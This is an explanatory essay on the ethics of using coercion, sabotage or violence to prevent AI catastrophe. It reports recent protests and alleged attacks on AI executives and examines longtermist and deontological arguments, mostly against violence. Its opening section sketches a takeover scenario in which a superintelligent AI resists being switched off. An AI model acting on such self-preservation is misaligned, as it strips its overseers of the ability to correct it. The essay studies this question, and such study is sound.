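# Political power, coercion and violence as means of preventing an AI catastrophe: the ethical arguments and the evidence

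## What means are in dispute, and what has been done so far?

Some AI researchers, and a growing number of people outside the field, believe that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. Writers on the subject call this an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Most people who hold this belief write, campaign and lobby. A few have blocked doors and gone to jail. In April 2026, prosecutors in San Francisco charged a young man, who had written about AI and extinction, with trying to kill the head of an AI company. These actions raise an old moral question about how much a person, a group or a government may do to others to prevent a disaster that those others do not expect or are willing to risk.

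The fear centres on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Developers train AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and nobody can yet reliably predict what a system will aim at in situations its training did not cover. Owners can switch off a system of ordinary ability if its aims are slightly wrong, but a system much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering might prevent that, since staying on and controlling resources would help it achieve almost any aim. There may then be no second chance to correct its aims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in court testimony that developers of ever more capable AI should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. More than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories signed a letter about a "real risk" that AI could outrun human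 understanding and control, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*.

Critics dispute different steps in this argument. Some think that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can accumulate until it outperforms everyone at everything, and that experiments, factories and alliances take time however intelligent the planner is. Others accept that very capable systems are coming but expect the dangerous faults to appear first in weaker systems, where engineers can still correct them. Still others think the whole scenario is possible but too speculative to weigh against harms that people suffer now. The moral question arises whoever is right, because informed people disagree widely and no experiment can safely settle the matter in advance. Anyone who acts on a high estimate of the danger therefore also affects people who hold a low one.

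### The range of means

The options for stopping or slowing AI run from a pamphlet to control of the world. This is a rough order of severity:

| Means | What people do | Coercive? | Violent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Argue, publish, march | No | No |
| Lobbying and elections | Press officials, back candidates | Not directly, but the resulting laws are | No |
| Strikes and boycotts | Withhold work or custom | Disputed | No |
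| Civil disobedience | Break the law openly and without violence to change a law or policy | Often, where it blocks work | No |
| Sabotage | Damage property or equipment to stop an activity | Yes | Against property |
| Violence against people | Injure or kill | Yes | Against people |
| State force | Fine, seize, imprison, at the extreme bomb | Yes | Sometimes |
| Decisive technological power | Use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one | Yes | Depends on the use |

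The table orders the means by the most that each could do, so some individual cases don't fit the order. For example, state force is listed after arson, but a fine for an unlicensed computing project is far milder than arson. The last row covers what AI safety writers call a pivotal act, a one-off action that stops everybody else from building dangerous AI. They usually imagine someone using a powerful AI to do this.

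Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by threatening to make them worse off, rather than by persuading them. The phrase "worse off" is awkward because it also covers acts that most people would call only pressure. A customer who cancels a subscription in protest makes an AI company worse off, but the company had no right to the customer's money. Padlocking the company's door deprives it of the use of its own office, which it does have a right to. Someone who thinks that nobody is entitled to train dangerous systems will see less of a wrong in the padlock, but it is still force.

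Peaceful politics also involves coercion when it seeks laws that the state will enforce. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a nationwide protest in October 2026 whose participants wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation from Congress. A protest tries to persuade people, but the laws these participants wanted would also bind those who remained unpersuaded. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reported that members of Maine's House of Representatives voted in April 2026 to block most data centres in the state until November 2027. Under such a law, a developer who built anyway would face lawful force, which is force that a state uses or threatens under public rules that people can know and comply with. Private violence is violence by individuals or groups without legal authority.

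People disagree about what counts as violence. The broad definition covers force that injures people or destroys property, while the narrow one covers only harm to people. There is a decent case for the narrow definition, because hurting a person is much graver than breaking a machine and English has no other handy word for harming people. But attacks on property often endanger people, whatever the attacker intends. Someone who sets a fire, for example, can't be sure that the building is empty or that the fire won't spread. Property damage also escalates, because owners and guards may use proportionate force to defend the property. And the public will see a movement that breaks things as violent, whichever definition the movement uses.

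The broad definition of violence has an unclear lower limit, since few people would call graffiti violent, while most would more readily use the word for smashing a window. But the broad definition obscures less than a narrow one, as long as speakers say which kind of violence they mean. Activists in the field have had to take a position on what counts as violence.

### Two organisations, a blockade and a disappearance

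Two protest groups appear often in accounts of these events, and they differ over what their members may do. One is PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. It wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can guarantee their safety, and to set up an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members stay within the law. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, they demonstrated in thirteen countries.

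Stop AI began in 2024 in Oakland, California, and seeks a ban on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its members practise civil disobedience. The group's non-violence policy allows blockades but prohibits damaging property, such as servers, as well as harming people.

Stop AI's members blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and police arrested some of them. The best documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025, when activists padlocked a chain across the front door of the company's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the activists they could keep protesting from the public pavement nearby, but the activists refused.

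One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, pleaded not guilty and argued that the danger from AI had made her act necessary. A jury rejected the argument in June 2026 and convicted her of interfering with a business, trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, all misdemeanours according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. She began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026, and IBTimes UK described her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. She said she wanted to "sound the alarm" about the race to superintelligence, and she has called for a global ban on it.

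Sam Kirchner's case is less clear. Kirchner, a 27-year-old electrical engineer, co-founded Stop AI. Another leader of the group said that Kirchner punched him in a quarrel over the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, and within days, in November 2025, he disappeared. His former colleagues feared that he meant to attack OpenAI, and they warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

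No attack took place. Kirchner's disappearance and the company's decision to shut its doors are established, but the only evidence of the threat itself is the word of people who knew him. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish digest of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, relayed a friend's memory of their last meeting, at which Kirchner said that he was finished and that it was too late for non-violence. If the friend remembers correctly, Kirchner had lost faith in the method of an avowedly peaceful movement after a year or more inside it. He was still missing in July 2026, so there has been no trial to test the allegations.

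### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired repeatedly into the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home. Neither was hurt, though bullets landed a few steps from the table where the boy plays. Gibson told WIBC that he counted at least 15 rounds (*Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*); other reports put the number at 13. A note with the words "No data centers" was on the doorstep.

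Gibson had just spoken in favour of a $500 million data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district. Residents had protested against it for months. According to Wu, local organisers feared that the site would set back an area that had already suffered industrial pollution, including from a lead facility. This dispute is the context for the note, which is the only evidence of motive. The police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" but named no suspect, and the gunman was still unknown in July. No published evidence connects the shooting with fear of extinction.

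Four days later, before dawn on 10 April, a man threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The device set an outside gate alight, and security staff put out the fire. Nobody was injured. Prosecutors say the man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone in it. Police arrested him there.

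There is much more written evidence of motive in this case. According to the FBI's complaint, he was carrying a document about the risk of AI to humanity and about killing Altman, with names and addresses that apparently belonged to AI companies' board members, chief executives and investors. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reported that he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction" and that prosecutors say he urged others to continue his work. He had also brought up "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

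These are all still allegations. Moreno-Gama faces two state counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). He is also charged with attempted arson and faces a separate federal case. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May.

The prosecution and defense disagree about what kind of act it was. In Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), San Francisco district attorney Brooke Jenkins called it an attempt on Altman's life, while public defender Diamond Ward called it a "property crime, at best". The dispute over what counts as violence also arises in this criminal case, where the answer depends heavily on what the defendant intended when he burned a gate.

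His state of mind also complicates the question of motive. Ward says he was in acute psychosis at the time and had earlier argued publicly for peaceful measures against the danger from AI. On 8 July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. The defence was not asking for diversion at that stage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He may have had both a sincere fear of extinction and a mental breakdown, and the written document does not show how much each contributed.

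In June it was also unclear whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout two days before the attack, and that they thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a plot. At the July hearing, the last reported step in the case, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

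### August and September 2026

The next notable protest was peaceful. On 10 August thirteen students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for two hours before police removed them. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, described it as a protest against AI, which leaves open whether the students were protesting about extinction, jobs or something else. Kaufmyn went to jail four days after the protest.

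In mid-September, vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and sprayed its walls with slogans, including "burn the data centers". They also damaged an AI company's building nearby. Police estimated that the group had about ten people. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman found nearby and released her without conditions, and no charge had been reported as of 19 September. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) opens with anxiety about an "AI doomsday", but the facts it reports do not link the attack to that fear, and the only slogan it quotes is about data centres.

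Mila would also be an odd target for someone worried about superintelligence, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems.

The incidents do not look like one campaign. Fear of extinction is the documented motive for Kaufmyn's blockade, which hurt nobody, the alleged motive for the attack on Altman's home, and the likely background to Kirchner's reported threats. In Indianapolis and Montreal, the only written evidence concerns data centres, which people oppose because of noise, pollution and land use as well as what the computers inside might one day do. Fear for jobs is not the documented motive in any of these cases, though it is common among AI's opponents.

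The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* found no demonstrable ties between the two April attacks. In the article, Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, objected to calling such attackers "lone wolves", because they share an online world even when they belong to no organisation. That seems fair for Moreno-Gama, whose online conversations are on record, but it is guesswork for the unidentified gunman.

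### How the organisations responded

Moreno-Gama had loose contact with both protest groups. PauseAI confirmed that he had posted on its public Discord chat forum in the weeks before the attack, and said he was never a formal member. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Moderators told him it would, and he stopped posting.

Both groups immediately condemned the attack. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the group exists to give people a peaceful and democratic way to act on their concerns, and that it would "double down" on lawful advocacy. He feared that more violence would follow and discredit an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence in both actions and statements, and that it had removed its co-founders the year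 before over "provocative statements regarding violence". This differs slightly from the account in which Kirchner lost his place over a punch, though they may both be true. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said "Violence will not help", but hoped that the shock would at least start a public conversation.

OpenAI thanked law enforcement and said that violence against anyone, whichever side of the debate they were on, had no place in a democracy. Altman published a photograph of his husband and their young son, hoping it would evoke some empathy, and suggested that a hostile magazine profile of him might have played a part. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI are justified.

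His colleagues disagreed with one another. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas has consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems reflect human needs and values, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to the suggestion that they should keep their concerns to themselves. He viewed Lehane's remarks less harshly after reading them in full. People outside the company went further than Lehane and blamed talk of extinction for the attack, a charge that the peaceful groups reject.

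Not everybody condemned the attack. Duffy found users of the social network X who called it "justified", and one who grouped Moreno-Gama and Mangione together as "heroes". Such posts are weak evidence of how many people agree, but they show that academics are not the only people discussing the moral question.

### Three questions that people run together

People who worry about AI often hear the taunt that if they really believed it would kill everyone, they would be attacking the companies. This test of sincerity assumes that an attack would reduce the danger, that reducing the danger would make the attack right, and that a private person may decide the matter on behalf of everyone else. Someone can firmly believe in the risk and reject all three assumptions.

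Whether an act would work is a question of fact, and the answer is often discouraging. When one person, company or facility drops out of AI development, others usually take over its work. It is hard to see how broken windows in Montreal could have delayed any dangerous system, even briefly. An act can also help or hurt its cause indirectly, through its effects on public sympathy, new laws and how governments treat the peaceful majority of a movement.

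Whether an act would work is a separate question from whether it would be right if it did, because some ways of preventing a disaster may wrong people so badly that success does not excuse them. But futility is close to a decisive objection to an act that harms someone, whereas a lawful march that changes no minds only wastes the marchers' time. Evidence that violence fails can therefore largely settle the moral case against it, though most of that case would still have to be argued if the evidence showed that violence succeeds.

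The means also differ in whether the people using them have authority. Suppose everyone agrees that a project at a data centre is dangerous. An inspector with a court order could have the power cut, or a neighbour could break in and cut it. Either would stop the machines, but the inspector acts under rules that the owner could have known and complied with, the owner can appeal, and someone can dismiss the inspector for getting it wrong. The neighbour answers to nobody until afterwards. The inspector's office has legitimacy, meaning the right to make and enforce decisions for others, and the neighbour does not. A legitimate body can still make bad decisions, as when a lawful government orders a needless killing.

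Reactions to Kaufmyn's conviction show how easily people in this debate talk past one another. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said she could go down in history as the Rosa Parks of AI risk. Jenkins, whose office had prosecuted her, said the verdict confirmed that protesters cannot put public safety at risk to advance a cause. Krueger was mostly talking about whether Kaufmyn was right, and Jenkins about what a protester may impose on other people. Neither addressed whether padlocking one company's door makes superintelligence less likely.

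## Do very high stakes override ordinary moral limits?

Suppose that a padlock on one company's door did make it less likely, by one chance in a million, that a superintelligence would kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive today, the padlock would save about 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion multiplied by one in a million). Compared with 8,000 lives, a trespass looks trivial, and by the same arithmetic so do an arson and a murder.

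Anyone who wants to get from that sum to a justification for serious wrongdoing needs something like five claims:

1. Extinction would be vastly worse than any ordinary crime.
2. When people can't be sure what will happen, they should weigh each outcome by its probability.
3. Some act open to them would make extinction less likely, if only slightly.
4. Nothing less harmful would do as much.
5. If the expected benefit exceeds the harm by a wide enough margin, the act is permissible, whatever kind of act it is.

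Hardly anyone rejects the first claim, though people disagree about why it is true. The other four are all in dispute.

### The size of the number and its sign

The cautious version of the argument counts only people alive today. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a bolder version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and the strong version holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many of today's decisions. Curran cites their population estimates in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). On a very conservative calculation, at least 100 trillion people are still to come, and a more reasonable estimate is a quadrillion (a thousand trillion). With a quadrillion future people, the one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth a billion lives.

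Some philosophers would not count these people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. So if the catastrophe is extinction, the figure stays near 8,000. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a future under badly designed AI might still have a huge population with worse lives, and that most views in population ethics count that as a loss.

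The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He began with a low estimate of 10 million billion future lives, which assumes that nobody leaves Earth, and calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He concluded that people who want to help humanity impartially should put this work ahead of nearly everything else. His rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He thought there were other moral ends too, so he did not treat the rule as absolute. The argument is mainly about where altruists should direct their effort, and applying it to what they may do to other people requires a further step.

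If the third claim is wrong, the expected-value calculation counts against the act. Let N be the number of lives at stake, d the size of the change in risk, p the probability that the act lowers the risk and q the probability that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is N × d × (p − q). Suppose d is one in a million, and the act is slightly more likely to backfire than to work, at 51% against 49%. If N is the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 160 lives. If N also includes a quadrillion future people, it is about 20 million. Whether the act is expected to save or lose lives depends on p and q, and a larger N makes a mistake about them more harmful. Pointing out how much is at stake therefore doesn't answer a doubt about whether violence works.

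Greaves and MacAskill consider a similar worry and reply that it is "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity". They are discussing funding for AI safety research, and their view is reasonable there because a failed research project mostly leaves things as they were. A firebombing could make things worse in several obvious ways, such as by winning sympathy for its target or giving companies a reason to be more secretive. Only evidence about how such acts have turned out can show whether the harmful effects are larger than the helpful ones.

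They also give an example that weakens the case for confident activism. Well-meaning longtermists in the Middle Ages could not have known what science would do for humanity, and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill still think people should act on their best estimates, with some allowance for what they haven't thought of. That seems right for donations, where a mistake mostly wastes money, but a mistaken holy war does much more harm, and other people suffer it.

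### Stakes sensitivity and its exception

Consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome, accept the fifth claim almost by definition. Most people aren't consequentialists. They believe in side constraints, which are moral limits, such as not killing the innocent, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. They also believe in prerogatives, which are permissions to favour one's own life and family over the general good. For them, proving that an outcome would be best doesn't settle whether anyone should bring it about, or is even permitted to.

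Greaves and MacAskill try to close part of that gap with their stakes-sensitivity argument. Its main principle is that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints are involved and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Many philosophers count it against Kant that he forbade lying even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, time with their families and some safety. Greaves and MacAskill apply the principle to donations and careers, such as a graduate's choice to train in AI safety rather than development economics, which breaks no constraint. They say that some acts, perhaps torture, may be wrong however much is at stake.

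That exception is more prominent than it used to be. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* responds to a 2019 version of the argument, on which constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. An arsonist could have found some support in that wording, but the 2021 principle doesn't apply to his case.

Mogensen had two objections to the older principle. He took one from a well-known case of T. M. Scanlon's. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think the rescuers ought to free him however many viewers they annoy. But with enough viewers, the total enjoyment lost would outweigh Jones's pain. If both claims are right, the best outcome may be the wrong one to choose even when a great deal is at stake.

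Mogensen's other objection uses the non-identity problem. Almost anything that changes the far future also changes who is born in it. He imagines Hiroko, who has an infection that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. He assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, so waiting gives the better outcome. Yet the blind child would have no complaint, because that child would never have existed if Hiroko had waited. Mogensen finds it plausible that Hiroko does nothing wrong by going ahead, and that she could make the same choice any number of times. The total loss could then grow without limit and never create an obligation to wait. By the same reasoning, a policy that leads to happier generations of different people could be enormously good without anyone having a duty to adopt it.

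This helps less against a would-be attacker than it seems to. Mogensen writes about the average welfare of people who are not yet born, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who exist now and have the ordinary complaint against being killed. He also suggests that the prospect of happy future lives has only justifying strength, so it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible but can't make any act compulsory. Permission would be enough for an attacker who needs an excuse. Mogensen's distinction doesn't rule out that future happiness could permit killing, though he never suggests that it could, and a reason that excuses parents for the burdens of another child may be much too weak to do so.

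Curran's objection does cover people now alive. In her example, a philanthropist can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die and whom the treatment will almost certainly save. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, cutting each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to five in ten million. In expectation the research saves 50 lives, but it barely improves any one citizen's chances, while the treatment almost certainly saves each patient. Curran thinks a small claim can count against a large one only if its holder could decently insist on it. She gives the example of a man who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road and must cross to help, despite a tiny risk of being hit. She concludes that tiny risks, however many people bear them, shouldn't add up to outweigh a nearly certain death.

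One reply is that somebody would die without the research, even if nobody can say who. Curran answers that an AI catastrophe would strike everyone together, so a future in which 50 people die for lack of the research is unlikely. Almost certainly nobody would die for lack of it, though there is a very small chance that 100 million people would.

The objection gets stronger if we replace the patients with the victim of an attack, because the patients are asking for help and the victim is asking only to be left alone. The objection does have a limit, since each person's claim would be serious and could count if an act cut everyone's chance of dying by ten percentage points. Curran also admits that her reasoning would be an argument against ordinary spending on natural disasters, which most people think is sensible. She leaves this conflict unresolved and wonders whether any theory can satisfy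 both intuitions.

Richard Yetter Chappell defends the principle in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* against another critic, Charlotte Unruh, who denies that there is a general duty to make things go best. He imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger, without burdening anyone. Refusing to press it because drowning wasn't one's chosen cause would be indecent. If a second button would support the arts, and only one could take effect, some people might think it permissible to choose the arts. But if the life-saving button would avert a genocide, choosing the arts would again be indecent. Permissions to follow one's own projects seem to shrink as the stakes rise.

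That point about prerogatives is persuasive, but it does not change the constraints. Chappell describes the principle as "extremely modest" and compatible with absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. So the academic defence of stakes sensitivity does not support breaking a serious constraint, and anyone who wants to do so needs a different theory.

### Constraints that give way

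Threshold deontology holds that side constraints apply until the harm to be averted passes some very high level. In *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, Cook calls it a popular alternative to absolutism. Its appeal comes from extreme cases. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends it by denying that one should allow a nuclear war rather than kill or torture one innocent person. Most people agree with him when the war is otherwise certain and the killing is certain to prevent it.

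According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that the threshold is ad hoc and arbitrary, and that deontologists added it to escape devastating counterexamples. Alexander also describes a case that is awkward for their view. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing an innocent person to save 999 people is murder, but killing the same person to save 1,000 is permissible. A rescuer who is one short could push a bystander into danger to make up the number, and then save all 1,000 by killing the innocent person.

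Moore answers the arbitrariness worry by comparing the threshold to a heap of stones: heaps exist even though nobody can say exactly how many stones make one. This deals well enough with the vagueness, but it doesn't explain why whatever protects an innocent person against the interests of 999 people should stop protecting them against the interests of 1,000. A natural answer is that the constraint was always a very heavy consideration that enough lives could outweigh. But then the constraint is just a large number in the same sum as everything else, and the argument from tiny probabilities can easily produce a larger one.

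### When the harm is huge and the probability is disputed

In Moore's cases, everybody can see the disaster coming, but informed people disagree about whether AI will cause one at all. A threshold theorist therefore has to say what the threshold measures.

The threshold at which the constraint against killing stops applying might be measured in expected deaths. Suppose it is a million. An act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 8,000 meets that threshold if we count only people now alive, and one in a billion is enough if we count a quadrillion future people. With future people included, almost any act that could conceivably affect AI would qualify, so the constraint would protect nobody whom a frightened person thought worth attacking.

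Or the theorist could require that the disaster be close to certain unless someone acts, and that the act will probably prevent it. No attack on a home or an office comes near that standard. But a strict version would not let even a 40% chance of extinction override ordinary moral limits, which seems reckless. An intermediate rule is probably right, requiring that the disaster be likely and that the act have a good chance of averting it, but nobody has a principled way to set the thresholds.

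The dispute about probabilities also matters in itself. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks that destroying a certain facility has one chance in 10,000 of averting it. Ignoring the chance of backfire, the expected number of lives saved is 160,000. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, it is 800, and for someone who expects the attack to backfire, it is negative. Nothing about the guard at the facility changes between these calculations, and a right not to be killed gives the guard little protection if it lapses whenever a stranger becomes pessimistic enough. A threshold theorist can reply that only reasonable estimates count, but reasonable estimates on this subject are very far apart.

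It can also be uncertain whether an act violates a moral constraint. An arsonist may believe that a building is probably empty, so the fire will probably kill nobody. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers the common proposal that people may act if they think they are sufficiently unlikely to be violating a constraint. He objects that any particular cut-off looks arbitrary and unmotivated. A threshold theorist judging an arson committed for the sake of AI safety therefore has to pick at least two cut-offs, one for the chance of killing someone and one for the good the fire might do.

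### Fanaticism

Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs cause problems even when nobody's rights are involved. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a million trillion). The gamble is a thousand times better in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Decision theorists call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such a gamble once the prize is big enough, however small the chance. A fanatical agent is easy to exploit. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger promises a reward so vast that a fanatical victim ought to hand over the wallet on the tiny chance that the promise is true.

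Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They tentatively stand by the argument because avoiding fanaticism also creates problems. They cite Beckstead and Thomas, who describe a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a much better prize. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must refuse one of the steps leading to it. They must then hold that, for some very small drop in probability, no increase in the prize is large enough to compensate, which is also hard to believe.

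They also argue that the probabilities aren't tiny for society as a whole. They estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people sensibly wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. They are less sure about individuals. A $10,000 share of that billion would buy a one-in-ten-billion chance, and they admit that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small.

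Whether an act is justified depends on the probability that the act itself makes the difference, which is much lower than the probability of catastrophe. People who expect catastrophe often reply that they aren't fanatics, because a 10% or 20% chance of extinction is nothing like the chance that Pascal's mugger keeps his promise. They are right about that, but the chance that one person prevents extinction by attacking one building may well be so small that even Greaves and MacAskill would hesitate. Wearing a seat belt against a small risk also harms nobody else, whereas an attack can gamble with someone else's life. That needs a much better defence than expected value, even if gambling one's own savings on the same chance may be merely foolish.

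### Dirty hands and supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer accepted that leaders sometimes have to do terrible things, and he tried to say when. In a 1973 essay on what he called the problem of dirty hands, he imagined a politician whose forces have captured a rebel leader. The prisoner knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and they will go off within a day. The politician believes torture is wrong but orders it to find the bombs. Walzer thought the politician might have done what he should and still be guilty of a serious wrong, and that a good person in his position would know it. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill and then accept execution as punishment, but he noted that there is usually nobody to punish politicians.

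This is different from saying that the constraint lapses. The prisoner keeps his right, and the politician violates it to avert something much worse, which philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. (Whether someone who builds dangerous AI could lose that right through their own conduct is a separate argument.)

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that deliberately killing innocent people could be justified in a "supreme emergency". The danger had to be imminent and of a kind far worse than an ordinary defeat, and there had to be no other way of meeting it. He thought Britain's deliberate bombing of German cities might have been justified early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were the only weapon with which Britain could strike at Germany. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, Britain had other ways to win, and Walzer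 condemned the later raids, which killed most of the German victims. He allowed the exception only for political communities and the leaders who act for them. He thought individuals may fight their attackers but may not kill innocent people, even to save their own lives.

Human extinction would clearly be an extraordinary danger. It is much less clear that the danger is imminent, since even people who share the fear disagree by decades about the date. People can also still act through ordinary politics, which sometimes moves quickly, as the vote in Maine's House on data centres showed. A private attacker fails Walzer's test anyway, because he does not act on behalf of a community.

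The requirement that a danger be imminent is hard to apply to superintelligence. If nobody can stop a superintelligence once it exists, it may be too late to act by the time the danger is plainly imminent. One could instead require that this be the last chance to act. That change would be fair but dangerous, because people can't see that a chance was their last until it has passed, whereas Londoners in 1940 could see the bombers overhead. Many movements have believed too early that they had reached their last chance.

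### Does longtermism license atrocity?

In two 2021 essays, in *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that longtermism is dangerous because, if almost any cut in existential risk outweighs almost any number of present lives, leaders who take the view seriously could excuse mass killing. Torres has drawn on an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, but nobody knows who or where he is. A president who takes the expected-value argument literally might decide to destroy Germany to stop him.

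In this example, if only people now alive count, the nuclear strike saves 8,000 lives in expectation and kills more than 80 million people, which makes it absurd. If a quadrillion future people also count, it saves a billion lives in expectation, more than it kills. The argument for this atrocity therefore depends on adding possible future people to the same total as living ones, and on ignoring the chance that a nuclear strike would set off something worse.

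Alice Crary argued in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that even longtermists who don't contemplate violence, or who actively oppose it, offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like that of a murderous dictator.

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, accused Torres of quoting selectively. Bostrom did write that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but the sentence begins "for standard utilitarians", and according to Balwit he isn't a consequentialist himself. She also objected to reading philosophy papers as if they were instructions. Torres replied that the target was the view, not Bostrom, and that a field that sets out to change what powerful people do can't claim to be merely exploring ideas. Both have a point. Balwit is right about what Bostrom believes, but his beliefs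 don't settle what his argument would support if someone without his scruples used it.

In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the French Revolution's good long-term effects, if it had any, would justify the guillotine. They answer no for two reasons. First, when a moral constraint is this serious, it is much more plausible that it holds almost regardless of the consequences. Second, in almost all cases another option would do a similar amount of long-term good without the atrocity. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

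The first of these reasons doesn't come from longtermism itself, since neither the claim that the far future matters most nor the arithmetic behind it implies a rule against killing. Greaves and MacAskill take the rule from ordinary morality, as they're entitled to do, because longtermism was never meant to be a complete moral theory. But their position is under some strain, because they argue that a plausible morality becomes more consequentialist as the stakes rise, yet they hold the gravest constraints fixed. A threshold deontologist would let even those constraints give way when the stakes are high enough, and here the stakes are as high as they can be. Someone who already believes in firm constraints can be a longtermist without contradiction, but the longtermist argument gives no one else a reason to adopt them.

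The second reason does follow from the theory, given some facts about the world. If a peaceful option would otherwise do about as much good, it has higher expected value because it spares the victims. Consequentialists also have reasons to distrust their own calculations and keep to rules. A strictly utilitarian longtermist can give only replies of this kind, and because they hold "in almost all cases", in the footnote's words, they are weaker than a prohibition.

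## Which ways of seeking political influence are legitimate?

Politics is the main alternative to violence for people who fear superintelligence. It needn't injure anyone, but it is still an attempt to gain power over people who disagree, and some ways of gaining that power are hard to defend.

### The case for seeking power

A rule about AI is not binding until a legislature passes it. In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) pressed this point on readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Many of them had applauded an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligence, called for strict, globally enforced limits on AI development. Kuperman asked how they expected to get such a law without a political movement behind it.

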